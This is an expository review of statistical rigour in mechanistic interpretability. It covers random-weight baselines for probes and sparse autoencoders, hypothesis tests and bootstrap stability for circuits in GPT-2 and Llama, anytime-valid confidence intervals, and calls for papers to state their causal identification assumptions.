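Correcting for the number of tests would not be enough in interpretability, because a real pattern can still be misleading. Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an early language model from Google, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still use these activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. A random network turns different words into different activations, so the probe could probably pick up words such as "awful", and its success is not evidence of what BERT learns in training.

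The natural control is to repeat the analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, Méloux and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The test used 20 random copies of the network, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the trained network passes at the 5 percent level only if it beats every copy. On a larger set of 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The middle layers did pass when the probes had to identify parts of speech. The sentiment result is weak evidence that training added nothing, because one copy that scores well by chance is enough to make the trained network fail, and the trained network's advantage grew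 in later layers.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on five versions of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones
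- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token) left in place
- a control with trained weights, in which every token entered as fresh random numbers each time it occurred.

For each of 100 features per autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, generated a description from texts that activated the feature. The model was then given passages with some words marked, and predicted from the description whether those were the words that activated the feature. The feature's score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

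The control scored near chance, but in many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained one, especially in the larger models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of the trained one. A likely reason is that a given word always enters these networks as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Such features are easy to describe. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers".

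Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many words each feature responded to. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many words while still fitting their descriptions. In the random networks, features mostly kept responding to only one or a few words.

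Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score does not prove that features reflect learned computation. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Their conclusion is right, and the score is even weaker evidence for causal claims, because it measures how well a description matches a feature's activity without testing what the feature does. Random networks can also pass interventional tests, as the results with flexible alignment maps showed.

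### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival hypotheses about the computation. The researcher first chooses a set of questions, the kinds of explanation to consider and a measure of error, D. If the network's true answer to question q is A(q), and explanation e predicts Sₑ(q), the best explanation is the one with the smallest average error,

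L(e) = average over q of D(A(q), Sₑ(q)).

An explanation of a circuit can be tested on questions about what the model outputs after various sets of heads are removed. If two explanations tie for the smallest error, more data of the same kind will never separate them. For example, if a backup head fully replaces the main head when the main head is removed, only questions about removing heads can show that a full explanation needs both.

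Under this proposal, researchers still choose their own questions, so two teams can explain the same network differently and both be correct. If both teams write down their questions, others can see whether they disagree about the network or only about what to ask.

### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already tested circuits against rivals of this kind. They examined six published circuits, two of which researchers had built into small transformers by hand. The others were the indirect-object circuit, a circuit that picks a year later than a given one, a circuit that continues repeated sequences ("induction") and one that completes the documentation of computer code ("docstring"). Three strict tests compared each circuit with an ideal:

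| Test | What an ideal circuit does | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscores the full model on about half of the prompts, here 40 to 60 percent | Both hand-built circuits |
| Independence | Takes everything relevant with it when removed, so that the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the original's | Both hand-built circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Contains only connections that matter more than ones from a randomly added path | Both hand-built circuits, induction, docstring |

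The indirect-object and later-year circuits, the only two from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. About 20 percent of the connections in the first and 50 percent in the second could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant departure from the ideal. A test with too few prompts detects fewer departures, so circuits pass more easily. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure, which makes failures more informative than passes.

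To pass a more lenient test, a circuit had to match the model better than at least 90 percent of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5 percent significance level, this meant beating 96 of them. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent as many connections as the whole model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though they are not the complete and minimal mechanisms that the word "circuit" suggests.

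### How far a circuit depends on the prompts

Another way to check a circuit is to repeat the search that found it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: predicting indirect objects, predicting later years, and matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. For each prompt, the search scores each connection by how much the output changes when the connection carries its value from a corrupted prompt. It then averages the scores over prompts and keeps the strongest connections.

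The researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. This procedure, called the bootstrap, imitates collecting new data. They also reworded prompts, varied the strength of the corruption and replaced averages with medians. To compare two circuits with connections E₁ and E₂, they used the Jaccard index,

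J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|,

which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. They also counted how often each circuit gave a different answer from the full model.

Nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, it varied widely from sentence to sentence, so approximation doesn't explain all of the variation. Faster methods, which estimate effects from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes), added further error.

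These two sources of instability call for different responses. If a connection has an effect of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, the variation is a fact about the network, and the average of 0.5 describes neither half. If a circuit keeps the 200 strongest connections and the 200th and 201st are almost equally strong, changing a few prompts can swap them without any real change in the mechanism.

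Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the estimation error with a better formula. Gradient methods move gradually from the corrupted input to the clean one in K steps. Let aₖ be an activation at step k and gₖ the output's sensitivity to it. The older and newer scores are

old = (a_K − a₀) × average of gₖ, and new = Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

The new score counts the sensitivity only while the activation is changing. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the circuits it found overlapped with one another at least as much as the old score's circuits did, and often more. Wu and colleagues prove that it ranks contributions correctly when they are additive, but it can be wrong when they aren't. If the output is a × b, and a rises from 0 to 1 before b does, the new score gives all the credit to b, although removing either would bring the output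 to zero.

A better formula did not make circuits agree across different wordings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subjects and verbs in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing between groups. The researchers doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their evidence on this point comes from two small models, and larger models may reuse more of their components. Still, a claim about how a network matches verbs to subjects should name the templates used, and a test on fresh prompts should include new templates.

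Some apparent instability comes from the measure. Wu and colleagues score a circuit's error on a prompt as |1 − c/m|, where m is the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and c is the change in the circuit's output. If m is 0.50 and c is 0.54, the error is 0.08. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.05, c and m still differ by 0.04, but the error is 4. A reasonable circuit can therefore score very badly on prompts where the full model's output barely changes.

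### Error estimates that allow early stopping

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary 5 percent significance test does not account for this. When there is no effect, someone who checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result will still report one about 19 percent of the time.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The researcher first defines the estimand as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated prompts and interventions. After n tests, a simple 95 percent interval extends

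bₙ = √[log(2/δₙ) / (2n)], with δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²),

on each side of the observed average. The δₙ are the chances of error allowed at each look, and they add up to 5 percent over all n. Looking at any time is therefore safe, but the interval is wide. After 2,000 tests it extends 0.070 each way, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

A second method uses imaginary bets to give narrower intervals. For each possible average m, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A researcher can therefore rule out m as soon as the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When scores vary little, this happens quickly for wrong values of m.

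Asiaee applied both methods to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, scoring each test by the share of the gap between corrupted and clean outputs that patching restored. For a circuit of 13 heads, certifying an average score of at least 0.90 took 102 tests with the betting method and 1,875 with the simple method. Certifying 0.95 took 357 tests with the betting method, while 2,000 were not enough with the simple method. A researcher who compares K circuits and reports the best one can keep the guarantee by dividing the 5 percent by K.

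A certificate still needs a control. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, and measured how often the simplified and original networks agreed after the same swap of activations between two images. When each remaining neuron was swapped 10 percent of the time, even a random choice of which neurons to keep gave 95 percent agreement, and the betting method certified at least 90 percent after 249 tests. When half of the remaining neurons were swapped, agreement fell to 52 percent. The 90 percent certificate was correct, but it gave no reason to think that those neurons were special, and it held only for mild swaps.

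Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem and leaves open whether an explanation captures the causal structure. More tests narrow the interval around an estimated effect, but they cannot show that the effect came through the proposed mechanism.

### Stating the assumptions

Identification assumptions are the conditions that connect a measured effect to a causal claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions, as papers in econometrics do. They object to researchers who report that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, or that an alignment scores well, as if this alone established the cause.

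In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions in part, and four stated none. Five treated a measure of success as causal support without separating the two, and three did so partly. In a second audit, of 30 papers, none had such a section either. Depending on how the auditors resolved their disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 substituted a measure of success for an assumption.

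Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts cannot show how common the problem is, and only one person coded them. The two coders in the larger audit saw titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't reveal whether a paper has a particular section. The zero out of 30 therefore adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed 57 percent of the time, when about 42 percent would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

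κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26.

Lin and Liu take this low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme could also produce low agreement. Some of the codes also seem harsh. The original paper on the indirect-object circuit is coded as having no falsifiability test, although its researchers looked for sets of heads whose removal would show that the circuit was incomplete, and found some.

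The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask each paper to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
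5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They list three assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching does not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the measure reflects the behaviour of interest. Stating these assumptions would have helped the researchers who studied the indirect-object circuit. Their search for bad sets of heads counts against the first assumption, so they would have to limit their claim to heads that nearly suffice for the task under a particular ablation. The second would have called for a check on later layers, about a year before Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the dormant-pathway problem in this model. For the third, the researchers could report how often the answer changes alongside the logit difference, since an edit can halve the model's preference for an answer without changing the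 answer it gives.

The list should also include the assumption that the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the variable under study. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" violates this assumption because it changes both the city and the state. The list should also include the number of components the researchers tried. Some claims require fewer assumptions. A researcher doesn't need the first two to claim that patching a feature changes the answer 54 percentage points more often than patching random directions, as long as they don't also claim that the network ordinarily uses the feature.
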